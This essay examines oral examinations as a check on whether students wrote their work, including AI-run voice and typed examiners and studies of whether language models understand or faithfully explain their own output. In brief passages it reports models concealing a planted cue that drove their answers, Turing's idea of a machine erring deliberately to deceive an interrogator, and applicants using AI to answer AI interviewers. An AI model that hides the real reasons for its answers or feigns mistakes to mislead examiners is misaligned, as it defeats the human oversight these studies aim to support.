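Ireland's Higher Education Authority suggested in 2025 that universities use an "oral assessment safeguard" when they doubt a student's work. Teachers could ask the student to explain or defend it, and the outcome could override the written submission. Staff at the University of Limerick tried to turn this into a policy and found it first needed a different name. In *Oral assessment as a safeguard for academic integrity*, Benini, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) call it a live review because its purpose is to verify who owns the work, not to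 regrade it.

In a live review, the examiner asks how the student produced the work, such as why she chose a method or built the argument as she did. The examiner may also change something in the assignment, for example by asking how the conclusion would differ without a particular assumption, but may not ask new questions about the wider topic. The examiner looks for consistent understanding, familiarity with the sources and awareness of the work's limitations. A discrepancy between the writing and the answers counts only if it is "substantial and systematic", so that the review doesn't penalize a student for writing better than she speaks.

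The ban on wider questions is sensible, but questions about a missing assumption test understanding rather than authorship, so a student who has studied a chatbot's essay may answer them well. Questions about how the student worked bear more directly on authorship, but they rely on memory. In the experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people came up with ideas for solving problems and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later they had to say which ideas and sentences were their own. Using AI made them remember this less accurately, most of all when they had done one step alone and the other with the chatbot. They also tended to be overconfident. A student who says an idea was hers when the chatbot suggested it may therefore be misremembering rather than lying.

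Benini and colleagues accept that a live review cannot detect misconduct with certainty and may take a lot of work. They suggest redesigning the assessment where integrity is the main concern. They don't say how many bad answers make a discrepancy systematic. Without a rule fixed beforehand, two examiners could hear the same conversation and reach opposite conclusions.

### The right of reply and what counts as proof

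University misconduct cases commonly use the civil standard of proof, which requires misconduct to be more likely than not. In the worked example, a failed viva doesn't meet that standard by itself. With a 23 per cent chance that the student didn't do the work, they probably did it, and at 50 per cent the two possibilities are equally likely.

Other evidence can help show which of the students who failed didn't do the work. Suppose the teacher checks the version histories of all 39 and finds that some students pasted in their text all at once. If these include six of the nine who didn't do the work and two of the 30 who did, then six of the eight, or 75 per cent, are guilty. The history helps because it doesn't depend on how well a student speaks. Quesnel and Stoesz likewise conclude that nobody should identify contract cheating, the outsourcing of work to someone else, from a single source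 of evidence.

A second viva is also useful because an unusually low score is always partly bad luck. At Bar-Ilan, students who were unhappy with a grade could ask to retake the AI examination. Sarne and colleagues report that scores were higher at the last attempt in 45 of 58 cases, with a median rise of 11 points out of 100. Some of those students had probably learned more in between, but people who ask for another attempt have usually just had a bad one, so their scores would tend to rise anyway.

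The student also needs to be able to answer the case against her. This requires at least telling her what the concern is, letting her look at her work and bring drafts, and allowing her to appeal to someone other than the examiner. The appeal needs a record of the viva. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* notes that a viva is hard to audit without a full transcript, and that even a transcript may leave out non-verbal influences on the examiner.

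The Bar-Ilan examinations were typed, so a complete transcript existed. Students could ask for it and appeal within a week, and teaching assistants reread the answers and the code. Five appeals contested the oral score, and all five succeeded. That is a good reason to keep records, but it isn't an error rate, because students appeal only when they think they can win.

High standards of proof can discourage staff from reporting suspected cheating. TEQSA (2022), Australia's higher education regulator, cites research suggesting that many suspected cases go unreported because staff think proof is too difficult or takes too long. Students may come to believe that nobody can punish them. A university can avoid part of this problem by giving marks for the oral itself, as Schaffer does. It then needs proof of authorship only if it also wants to punish a student for cheating.

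### Deterrence

Even if an oral exam detects little, a student who expects one has a reason to write her essay herself, or at least to learn what it says. Olivia Piserchia, one of Schaffer's students, told Gecker that it is harder to look someone in the eye and admit ignorance, which "makes you realize, 'I should study this.'"

Most of the evidence for this deterrent effect is what students say. According to CRADLE, vivas are among the assessments on which Australian students said they were least likely to cheat. In the Auth+ pilot, 15 of 24 students thought the software would deter people from handing in someone else's work, though only three thought their instructors should require it. Times Higher Education reports that structured orals greatly reduced misconduct in some subjects at the University of South Australia where they replaced written exams. A fall in recorded cases could mean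 that fewer students cheated or that staff caught fewer of them. But an Australian academic told researchers that "the thought of a viva didn't stop them", according to InDaily.

Two courses provide evidence beyond opinions. At Utah State University, students who faced an interview about every assignment did no better in supervised exams than the previous year's class. At Bar-Ilan, Sarne and colleagues told one group of students that the AI examiner would grade the first exercise and another group that automatic tests would, then swapped the groups for the second. Expecting the AI examiner made no difference to the median test score on either exercise. But nearly everyone's code already scored close to 100, so the tests couldn't have shown an improvement, and they didn't measure whether students had learned more.

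Deterrence and detection can also conflict. If a student expects a viva and studies the essay she bought, she learns something about the subject, but the examiner loses the main sign that she didn't write it. Brumby and colleagues want sampled students to hear about the viva shortly beforehand so that they will engage with the material. A teacher whose aim is learning should therefore announce the viva early and make it likely. Giving less notice would help catch ghostwriting, but more students who wrote their own essays months ago and needed an evening to remember them would also fail.

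## Hidden help and software examiners in remote orals

Every oral examination depends on the student giving the answers herself, without help. An examiner in the same room can check most of that by looking. Over a video link, the speaker may be someone else, or may be repeating what a friend or a chatbot supplies. A student who bought her essay may then not have to study it and remember what she learned, as she would for a viva in person.

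Hidden help lets a few more cheats through, and it also makes both passes and failures less informative. In the earlier example, nine of the ten students who hadn't done the work failed the questioning, and so did 30 of the 90 who had. Suppose five of the nine now get help and pass. The 30 who did the work still fail, so only four of the 34 failures are correct, or 12 per cent instead of 23. Of the 66 students who pass, six didn't do the work. That is 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the whole class, so the teacher learns almost nothing from a pass.

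### What employers have seen

Many employers have interviewed online since the pandemic, so they have more experience of the problem than universities do. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) reports that 6 per cent of 3,000 job candidates surveyed in the second quarter of 2025 admitted to posing as someone else in an interview or having someone pose as them. People tend to under-report such things, but the figure also counts both the stand-ins and the people they stood in for, so it isn't the share of interviews with the wrong person on screen.

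Any candidate can use a chatbot without finding the willing stand-in that impersonation requires. Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025) reports that candidates in technical interviews on Zoom, who might once have done a quick web search, can now get whole answers off camera. This weakens the examiner's best tool, follow-up questions, which work because they eventually go beyond what a candidate has prepared. A candidate who gets help during the conversation can get help with the follow-up questions too.

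*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026), a paper on hiring software engineers, accepts that a correct answer may no longer show who did the reasoning, but finds no support for the claim that remote interviews provide no useful information. How much they still provide depends on how many candidates have help and how good that help is, and there is little evidence on either. The paper suggests letting candidates use AI where the job involves it, then judging how they break down a problem, check the output and modify the result. A university could do this in a course that teaches working with AI, but it wouldn't learn what the student can do alone.

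Some employers have also replaced the interviewer with software. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI-run job interviews, collected comments from Reddit forums where applicants swap tips. Twenty-six users described using outside aids, and one comment recommended having an AI voice bot give the answers ("just let AI talk to AI"). People who post on such forums aren't typical applicants, so the comments show that some applicants use such aids but not how often.

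### What meeting in person restores

Axios reported that Google, Cisco and McKinsey have brought back some face-to-face interviews, and a recruitment firm in Dallas estimated that its clients' requests for them had risen from 5 to 30 per cent in a year. An examiner who meets a student in person can check her identity, see the whole room, and hand her a page with a planted error to correct on the spot. That makes a stand-in or a hidden second screen much harder to use, but it doesn't deal with a device the student is wearing.

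1News' *Uni student caught wearing smart glasses in exam* (September 2026) reported that an invigilator at the University of Auckland had spotted a student wearing smart glasses in a test, after an announcement had banned them. Staff took the glasses away and let the student finish. The university later imposed a penalty, which it wouldn't disclose. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist there, said that such glasses can record questions and send them to a helper, and that most can display text that only the wearer can see.

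An assessment expert called the case "the tip of the iceberg" in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) and warned that banning the technology would not solve the problem. The expert may well be right, but we can't tell from one caught student how many others staff missed.

The Auckland reports describe a supervised test. Such a device is probably harder to use in a viva, because the examiner sits close to one student instead of watching a hall, though the examiner is also listening and thinking of the next question. Auckland's invigilators now look for glasses with unusually broad hinges or bridges, and can put tape over the camera if a student needs the lenses to see. Tape helps less in an oral, because the examiner asks the questions aloud. Universities would do better to decide beforehand which glasses and other devices students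 may wear, including students who need them because of a disability.

In a perfectly secure room, the examiner can be fairly sure that the student's answers are her own but still not know who wrote her essay.

### A software examiner at New York University

Meeting every student takes staff time, so some universities are trying software instead. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a spoken final exam for an undergraduate course at New York University (NYU) on managing AI products. Students had been handing in thoughtful project analyses, yet many could not explain a single decision when questioned in class. An AI voice examined 36 students in December 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. They took the exam at home, at any time in a nine-day window, and recorded themselves by webcam. The exam averaged 22 minutes for the first class and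 30 for the second.

The exam had three phases, each run by a separate AI agent. The first agent asked for the student's name and university ID and checked them against the class list. In spring, a personal link largely replaced this step. The second agent asked about the student's team project. One team, for example, had designed a system that tags the amenities in Airbnb hosts' photos. A typical question was whether a false positive or a false negative would be worse for the product, with a follow-up about what that mistake would mean for a user. The third agent discussed one of eight cases from the course, such as Zillow's attempt to buy homes using price predictions.

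The exam was cheap. A $99-a-month subscription to a voice service covered all the talking, and grading cost about $0.29 per exam in the first class and an estimated $0.96 in the second. A university that had used up its subscription would pay about $3.40 for a 30-minute exam, or $3,400 for 1,000 students, compared with about $25,000 for two human examiners at $25 an hour. These figures exclude staff time for supervising and checking, and the four to eight hours it took to write a new exam and mark scheme.

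### How the examiner misbehaved

The NYU voice agent was instructed never to ask two questions in the same turn, but it did so in 31 per cent of its questioning turns in the first class. In one turn it asked who the product's user was, what that user would decide differently, what the main measure of success was and which other measure might get worse. One student said it kept asking three or four questions at once even after being told to slow down. For the second class, Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a program that detected such turns and made the agent try again, which cut the rate to 11 per cent. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports the same fault in another AI interviewer, which asked questions with several parts in 28.7 per cent of its question turns despite a similar instruction.

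The graders were told to make allowances, so if a student answered only some of the questions in a turn, they marked only those answers. This is fair to a student who lost track, but it also lets a student skip a question she can't answer.

When a student asked the agent to repeat a question, it tended to reword it in a way that changed the meaning. Explicit instructions reduced this but didn't stop it, so the graders gave credit for answering any version. Much of the benefit of a structured oral comes from asking everyone the same thing, which the agent did not reliably do.

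The agent also treated pauses for thought as a lost connection, asking "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence. Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't end the interruptions, and the next version will wait 30. A student who stammers or is working in a second language could need that long. The first class also disliked the agent's voice, which was cloned from a professor's conference talk, and one student asked for it to be made "less mean."

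The agent had instructions to pick one of the eight cases at random, but in the first week it picked Zillow in six of seven exams. With random selection, some case would come up that often in only about one in 5,000 weeks of seven exams. Nobody could have noticed the problem from a single exam. After the instructors removed Zillow, the agent chose a case on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22 exams. Students who sat the exam later could have learned from earlier students which case to prepare. In spring an ordinary random-number program chose the cases, and none came up in more than 22 per cent of exams.

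A human examiner who favours one topic or interrupts too soon may go on doing it for years. With the software examiner, complete transcripts let the researchers count the mistakes, and they could correct some of them for every student at once. But because every student has the same software examiner, a fault nobody notices affects the whole class.

### How well the graders agreed

Three language models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, each scored every transcript from 0 to 4 on problem framing, metrics and economics, risk and ethics, experiment design, and communication. Each model then received the scores from the other two, with their reasons and quotations from the transcript, and could revise its own scores. Claude then combined the assessments into a mark out of 20.

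Ipeirotis and Rizakos measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80.

| | First class, graded alone | First class, after reading the others | Second class, graded alone | Second class, after reading the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three gave the same score | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Scores two or more points apart | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
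| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The figures of 0.86 and 0.90 measure agreement between graders who had already seen each other's marks. Two human examiners would also agree much better if they compared notes before marking. The figures comparable with independent examiners are 0.52 and 0.65. These are close to the 0.55 for pairs of psychiatry examiners watching the same candidate, but the comparison is rough because the coefficients and scales differ. Even the lower figures are somewhat inflated because they pool all five dimensions. They include the models' agreement that the whole first class was weak on experiments, which doesn't help to tell one student from another.

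Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that the models revised their scores in response to each other's evidence instead of simply meeting in the middle. They support this by noting that the most lenient model's scores moved furthest. In the first class, Gemini's average started at 16.3, GPT-5's at 13.7 and Claude's at 13.0. Gemini's then fell by 1.3 points, while Claude's rose by 0.9 and GPT-5's by 0.3.

But simple averaging would produce nearly the same pattern. If each model had moved its marks 44 per cent of the way towards the average of the other two, Gemini's would have fallen by 1.3, and Claude's and GPT-5's would have risen by 0.9 and 0.4. With averaging, the model that starts furthest from the others moves most, regardless of the arguments. Some of the written justifications cite particular moments in the transcript and reject a peer's criticism, which is better evidence of real revision,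 but they can't show that the revised mark was more accurate.

A human checks an exam if Claude's and GPT-5's final marks differ by more than one point out of 20, or if Gemini's is more than two points from their midpoint. In spring that rule flagged one exam in 37. In the first class, though, Claude's and GPT-5's marks differed by more than a point for 36 per cent of students before the models were shown each other's marks. Applying the rule to those first marks would have sent at least a third of the class to a human. Discussion may have settled these disagreements correctly, or it may only have hidden them from the human checker.

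All three models also graded the same transcript, and no student took the exam twice. The models' agreement therefore can't show whether a student would have got the same mark from different questions or on another day, which is where oral marks tend to vary most.

The check against human judgement was informal, as Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 exams in the first class. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, which were the most generous, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter marks after reading the evidence behind them. The instructor and the software therefore agreed more after the instructor had read the software's assessments, just as the models had agreed more after reading each other's. Only two students asked for a regrade, and neither got a higher mark. That is weak evidence that the marks were right, because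 a student whose mark is too high has no reason to complain.

### Whether the exam exposed unearned work

WHYY's *Perfect homework, blank stares* quotes Ipeirotis telling the Associated Press what the exam was for: "Were you a free rider? Did you outsource everything to AI?" The study can't show whether the exam answered those questions. No group of students was known to have submitted unearned work, so we can't count how many such students passed or how many others failed.

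The argument depends instead on the claim that students "cannot improvise consistent answers" about decisions in work they didn't do. Nobody tested this claim, and the exam's design gives some reason to doubt it. The agent had a summary of each project but couldn't see the students' slides or code, and many of its scripted questions would suit almost any product. A good student who had never worked on the Airbnb project could probably explain, from a one-sentence description, why wrongly listing a swimming pool is worse than missing one. Her answer would show that she had learned the course, which may be what the mark is for, but not that she had done her share of the project.

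Ipeirotis and Rizakos want a later version to ask about a particular slide, for example how the student validated a claim of 94 per cent accuracy. That would better test who did the work. The claim about improvising would be fairly easy to check. Volunteers could study another team's project for an evening and defend it as their own, and graders who didn't know which students were the volunteers could mark the transcripts.

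Ipeirotis and Rizakos candidly discuss three threats to the exam: rehearsal, live AI coaching and a helper in the room. They welcome rehearsal, since a student who has practised until she can answer any follow-up question has learned the material, although her answers still wouldn't show whether she wrote the submitted work herself. Instructors can review the recording for signs of a helper, but they may miss one who stays out of the webcam's view. There is no good answer to live coaching, because neither the transcript nor the video would reveal a fluent student who repeated an AI system's answers naturally. They conclude that the format doesn't prevent all cheating but makes it harder than in unsupervised written work. That seems likely, although they didn't measure the effort involved.

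Students had mixed opinions of the exam. In the two classes, 70 and 66 per cent of survey respondents agreed that it tested their actual understanding. But half of the respondents in the first class said it measured their understanding worse than a written exam would, and only a fifth said better. In the second class, 41 per cent said worse and 22 per cent better. In the first class, 83 per cent found it more stressful than a written exam, as did 63 per cent in the second. More than half of each group would have preferred a written exam.

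### Typed examiners

*Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (November 2025) proposes software that simulates a viva to check whether a student wrote an essay. The student uploads the essay, the software asks four or five questions about it, and the student types the answers. The software then gives a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the student is the author. A human examiner gets the transcript and makes the final decision.

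The only examinee in the published demonstration was Lyndon Drake, one of the three researchers, who defended an essay he had written at Oxford in 2012 on whether Jesus opposed a legal device for avoiding the forgiveness of debts. The software gave a 95 per cent confidence score that he had written it. Nobody tried the same questions on a person who hadn't written the essay, so any well-read theologian could score equally high. All the questions were about the argument and none about how Drake had come to write it. The software also praised him for a parallel that wasn't in the essay, which is a sign of knowledge more than of authorship. The score would be a reliable probability only if researchers had collected many scores of 95 and found that about 95 per cent of those students had written their essays.

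NYU's researchers tried to manage hidden help with webcam recordings. The simulator's designers don't think home use is safe, because a student could have a chatbot write the replies. They want students to take the viva on secure computers in an invigilated room.

Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, tested a typed examiner more extensively at the University of Illinois. One AI agent talks to the student, while a second, which the student never sees, suggests what to ask next. Only the second agent has the mark scheme, so the first can't give away the answers. Before using the examiner on real students, the researchers had language models play 11 kinds of student, including one that confidently made things up and one that tried to extract the answers. The exam was about an invented scientific method, the "Korvath Procedure", because a model playing an ignorant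 student might otherwise reveal what it really knows. After they revised the software, all 11 got the marks they should have.

This is closer to a proper test than anything at NYU, because the researchers knew in advance who understood the subject. However, they had adjusted the software until it passed, and none of the pretend students had outside help. Eleven real students also used the system, making 41 attempts that did not count towards their grades. When a language model reread the complete transcripts, it gave the same grade as the live examiner only 35 per cent of the time. The live examiner had given the top grade in 20 of the 40 attempts it graded, while the second reading gave it in two.

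The live examiner had been crediting students with ideas that its own questions supplied, much as von Osten credited his horse with answers he had cued. Challen and Zilles confirmed this with a new pretend student that knew everything but offered only one fact at a time when asked. It got the top grade, when it should have received a middling one at best. When the hidden agent probed the student's short answers, it passed terms from the mark scheme to the agent asking the questions.

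WHYY reports that NYU's examiner gave clues to students who stumbled, which could have had the same effect. The graders' instructions included many allowances for the examiner's faults but no requirement to discount ideas it had supplied. Challen and Zilles now plan to take the final grade from a second reading of the whole transcript. Their two software graders that worked this way gave exactly the same grade 65 per cent of the time. The two researchers separately marked ten transcripts and agreed on six.

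They also recommend using the system at home only for practice and holding exams that count in a supervised room. They piloted the supervised version on locked-down university computers, though those marks didn't count towards grades. A university that follows this advice can still examine hundreds of students at once without hundreds of examiners, but its students lose the freedom to take the exam wherever and whenever they like, which NYU students praised most.

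## Questioning a machine: does a good answer show understanding?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing pointed out that people already play the game with only one witness, in the viva voce, to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Harry Collins later used a version of the game to test his own knowledge of physics.

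### Turing's viva

In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and also "know that it had written it". Turing replied by imagining a viva in which the machine has to defend its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day".

The interrogator first asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan, which shows that it can predict how a change would affect the line's rhythm. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, so the witness needs a different reason. It answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator then asks a seemingly unrelated question, whether Dickens's Mr Pickwick reminds the witness of Christmas, and the witness agrees that he does, in a way. But Christmas is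 a winter's day, the interrogator says, and Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness distinguishes a typical winter's day from a special one, defending its earlier answer against an objection based partly on its own words.

The interrogator stays with one line of the poem and makes the witness defend each answer, which the examiners of British general practitioners mostly failed to do. Turing didn't set out a formal argument, but the passage suggests one:

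1. The witness gives apt answers, over a sustained conversation, to questions nobody foresaw.
2. Stored replies could not supply such answers.
3. A witness that works out apt answers, instead of retrieving them, understands the subject.

The witness's answers show understanding. Jefferson had dismissed a machine's signals of emotion as "an easy contrivance", which Turing took to mean something like a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. Turing doubted that Jefferson would describe a machine that way if it could answer as the witness did. He argued that anyone who rejects this kind of evidence for machines should reject it for people, since we can't feel other people's thoughts either.

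### Block's stored conversations and Searle's room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that stored replies could be enough for a machine to pass a test of conversation. He imagined programmers listing every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. Their machine finds a listed conversation that begins like the one so far and types the next line from it. Block thought this machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster, even though it would pass any one-hour viva.

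Nobody could build this machine. If an interrogator chose from only 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, or several billion for every atom in the Earth. Block knew this, but he was attacking the idea that understanding simply consists of answering well, and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in 2007 that a conversation can be good evidence of intelligence without being a definition of it. No physical device can store that many conversations, so a machine that passes must be doing something more general than looking up whole conversations.

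An examiner needs only Shieber's weaker claim, but ruling out a complete list of conversations doesn't rule out a large partial one. A language model can't store every conversation, but it can reproduce a lot of memorized material and adapt it to the question. It may therefore answer some questions largely from memory and work out others.

John Searle had disputed a different inference in 1980, from working out answers to understanding them. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules for matching symbols he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

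According to the best-known reply, the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system that does understand, even though the man can't report what it knows. Other critics suggested connecting the program to a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols would relate to things in the world. Searle replied that the cameras' signals would reach the man as more symbols.

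An oral examination could not settle whether Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, because Searle stipulates that its answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If understanding is a set of abilities, the room as a whole understands to the extent that it can explain its answers, apply them, vary them and correct them. People who think understanding is an inner grasp will disagree, but they have no reason to expect the room's next answer to be worse, and the next answer is usually what matters to anyone relying on a machine.

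In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a doctor who asks a language model about a puzzling case and receives an unusual diagnosis. The model may score 95 per cent on a medical benchmark, but she needs to know whether to trust it on this patient. She can't check its record on similar cases, because she doesn't know which cases are similar until she knows what the disease is. They argue that she has to ask whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together, and that this is a question about understanding even if she avoids the word.

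### What examiners take for granted about people

An examiner hears perhaps five answers and draws a conclusion about everything the student wasn't asked. This works fairly well for people, but it depends on several assumptions that are much less safe for language models.

Oral examination assumes that someone who shows a few abilities probably has many related ones. Someone who explains a disease well can usually also predict its course and notice a wrong diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann accept this assumption for people but argue that it is risky for language models. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day, with each group working from notes left by earlier ones. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but together they must return a single verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each of a model's outputs. A good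 explanation may therefore come from different mechanisms than a calculation on the same subject, and a bad answer may hide a sound procedure that other mechanisms overrode. The difference between models and people is one of degree, since people can also explain things they can't do, as Collins could explain gravitational-wave detectors without being able to build one.

Examiners also assume that candidates have had limited time to prepare. A student who bought an essay may have had one evening with it, while a model's training may have covered the textbook, the past papers and other people's discussions of the question the examiner thinks is new. West and colleagues (2023) note in *The Generative AI Paradox* that an average reader would need more than 32 years just to read all of Wikipedia.

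Students normally have to work to explain a subject fluently, so one who can talk clearly about statistical tests for ten minutes has probably studied them, even if she memorized some phrases. A language model writes clearly about almost anything, whether or not the content is right, so its fluency is very weak evidence of knowledge.

Finally, examiners rely on people making mistakes in familiar patterns. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if only people who understand the concept can answer all of them correctly. It shows that a keystone for people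 is a valid test for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. If models can be wrong in other ways, a model might pass the test and still misunderstand the concept.

Turing also considered that a machine might give itself away by being too accurate at arithmetic. He suggested that it would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621. The correct total is 105721, and Turing doesn't mention the error.

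### Models questioned about their own output

West and colleagues described questioning a model about its own output as "akin to an oral examination". They had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write passages and then answer multiple-choice questions about them. In one task, the model expanded a one-sentence summary into an article and then had to pick the best summary of that article. The models often made mistakes, and people answered more accurately about the same text, although they hadn't written it. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

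West and colleagues concluded that models can produce text without understanding it as well as a person with the same writing ability would. But they assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. That assumption isn't always safe, since about a third of the Finnish programming students struggled to explain programs they had submitted.

Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024), in the later study *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, tested language models on kinds of questions that researchers had already put to students. They had GPT-3.5 write 60 short programs and generated 399 questions from them, such as how many times a loop would run. GPT-3.5 answered 69 per cent correctly and GPT-4 answered 88 per cent, though GPT-4 was reading another model's code rather than its own. On questions that required following a program step by step,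 GPT-4 did better than students in earlier studies, who got between 30 and 50 per cent right.

Some of the models' mistakes resembled students' mistakes, such as misjudging what a step of the program does, but others were less human. GPT-4 tended to answer first and justify it afterwards, and in 14 of its 47 wrong answers it began a sound explanation and then invented something to fit its earlier answer. For example, after answering that a loop ended on line 6, it correctly explained that line 7 was inside the loop, but still concluded that the loop ended on line 6. A human examiner who heard only the first half of that explanation might well have given it credit.

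Mancoridis and colleagues tested more directly whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They misclassified about 27 per cent of examples, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

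This is good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to what those models could do. It is weaker evidence that the models differed from people, because no group of people did the same tasks. Students can also recite definitions they can't use, which is why examiners ask them to apply the definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by simulating a stricter test that also required several correct classifications, but passing it made a model only modestly more likely to get the next ten right.

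Newer models are far more capable than these, but studies from 2026 still found a version of the same weakness when a familiar method no longer applied. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics that no textbook could have prepared them for. In one invented world, force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing is pushing it. The models had to work out such a world's laws from everyday descriptions, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations.

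The models succeeded in 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 under Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world. There they almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got its size wrong by going back to the equations of real physics. An examiner who asked only whether something would get faster or slower would have missed these errors. When the models reviewed their own work, they also reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. The samples are small, and other language models did most of the marking.

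*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes another useful kind of question. The researchers changed one condition in a standard problem so that the usual method would give a specific wrong answer, which they calculated in advance. Models solved 42 per cent of the hardest group of problems, where the change moved the problem into a different physical regime. On the clearest example, seven of the nine model set-ups gave exactly the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. Letting the models reason before answering narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Teachers could use the same design, because the predicted wrong answer shows which method a student memorized.

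### Whether an explanation matches the computation

When an examiner asks a student why she used the median, he hopes to hear the reason that led her to it. Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. A sensible explanation can still be unfaithful, like a justification the student came up with the night before the viva.

When a model explains an earlier answer, it runs a new computation with that answer as part of its input. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever produced the answer, so the model may be making up a plausible story. Questions about authorship have the same problem. An examiner can ask a student about an abandoned first attempt because the student may remember it, but a model that sees only the finished text has nothing comparable to recall.

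Eftekharizadeh tested models' explanations by planting a known cause for their answers. Before each multiple-choice question, the model read that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small open models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When explaining their choices, three of the four models tested credited the expert in no more than 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

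An examiner who read only the explanations would have missed the main reason for many of the answers. But the expert's opinion could have influenced the explanations without appearing in them. Eftekharizadeh looked for this influence inside the models but couldn't determine whether it was there. The most promising internal signal changed the explanations, but a signal made by the same procedure from scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect.

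Larger models gave more encouraging results in a test that anyone can understand without looking inside them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help somebody else predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the decision for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

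gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 84 per cent with it, the explanation removes 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20 per cent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That is plausible, but a model could have this advantage without observing its own computation, because the same tendencies could shape both its decision and its explanation.

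Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so a single follow-up question undermined an explanation that had sounded reasonable.

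Questions about what a model would do in general work less well than questions about a decision it has just made. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to forecast their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their forecasts barely correlated with what they did (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models seemed to be drawing on a general idea of how AI systems behave. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no detectable improvement in knowledge specific to themselves.

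It isn't clear that bigger models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues also found that larger models tended to give more faithful explanations in both families of open models they tested, but found no clear trend among the commercial ones.

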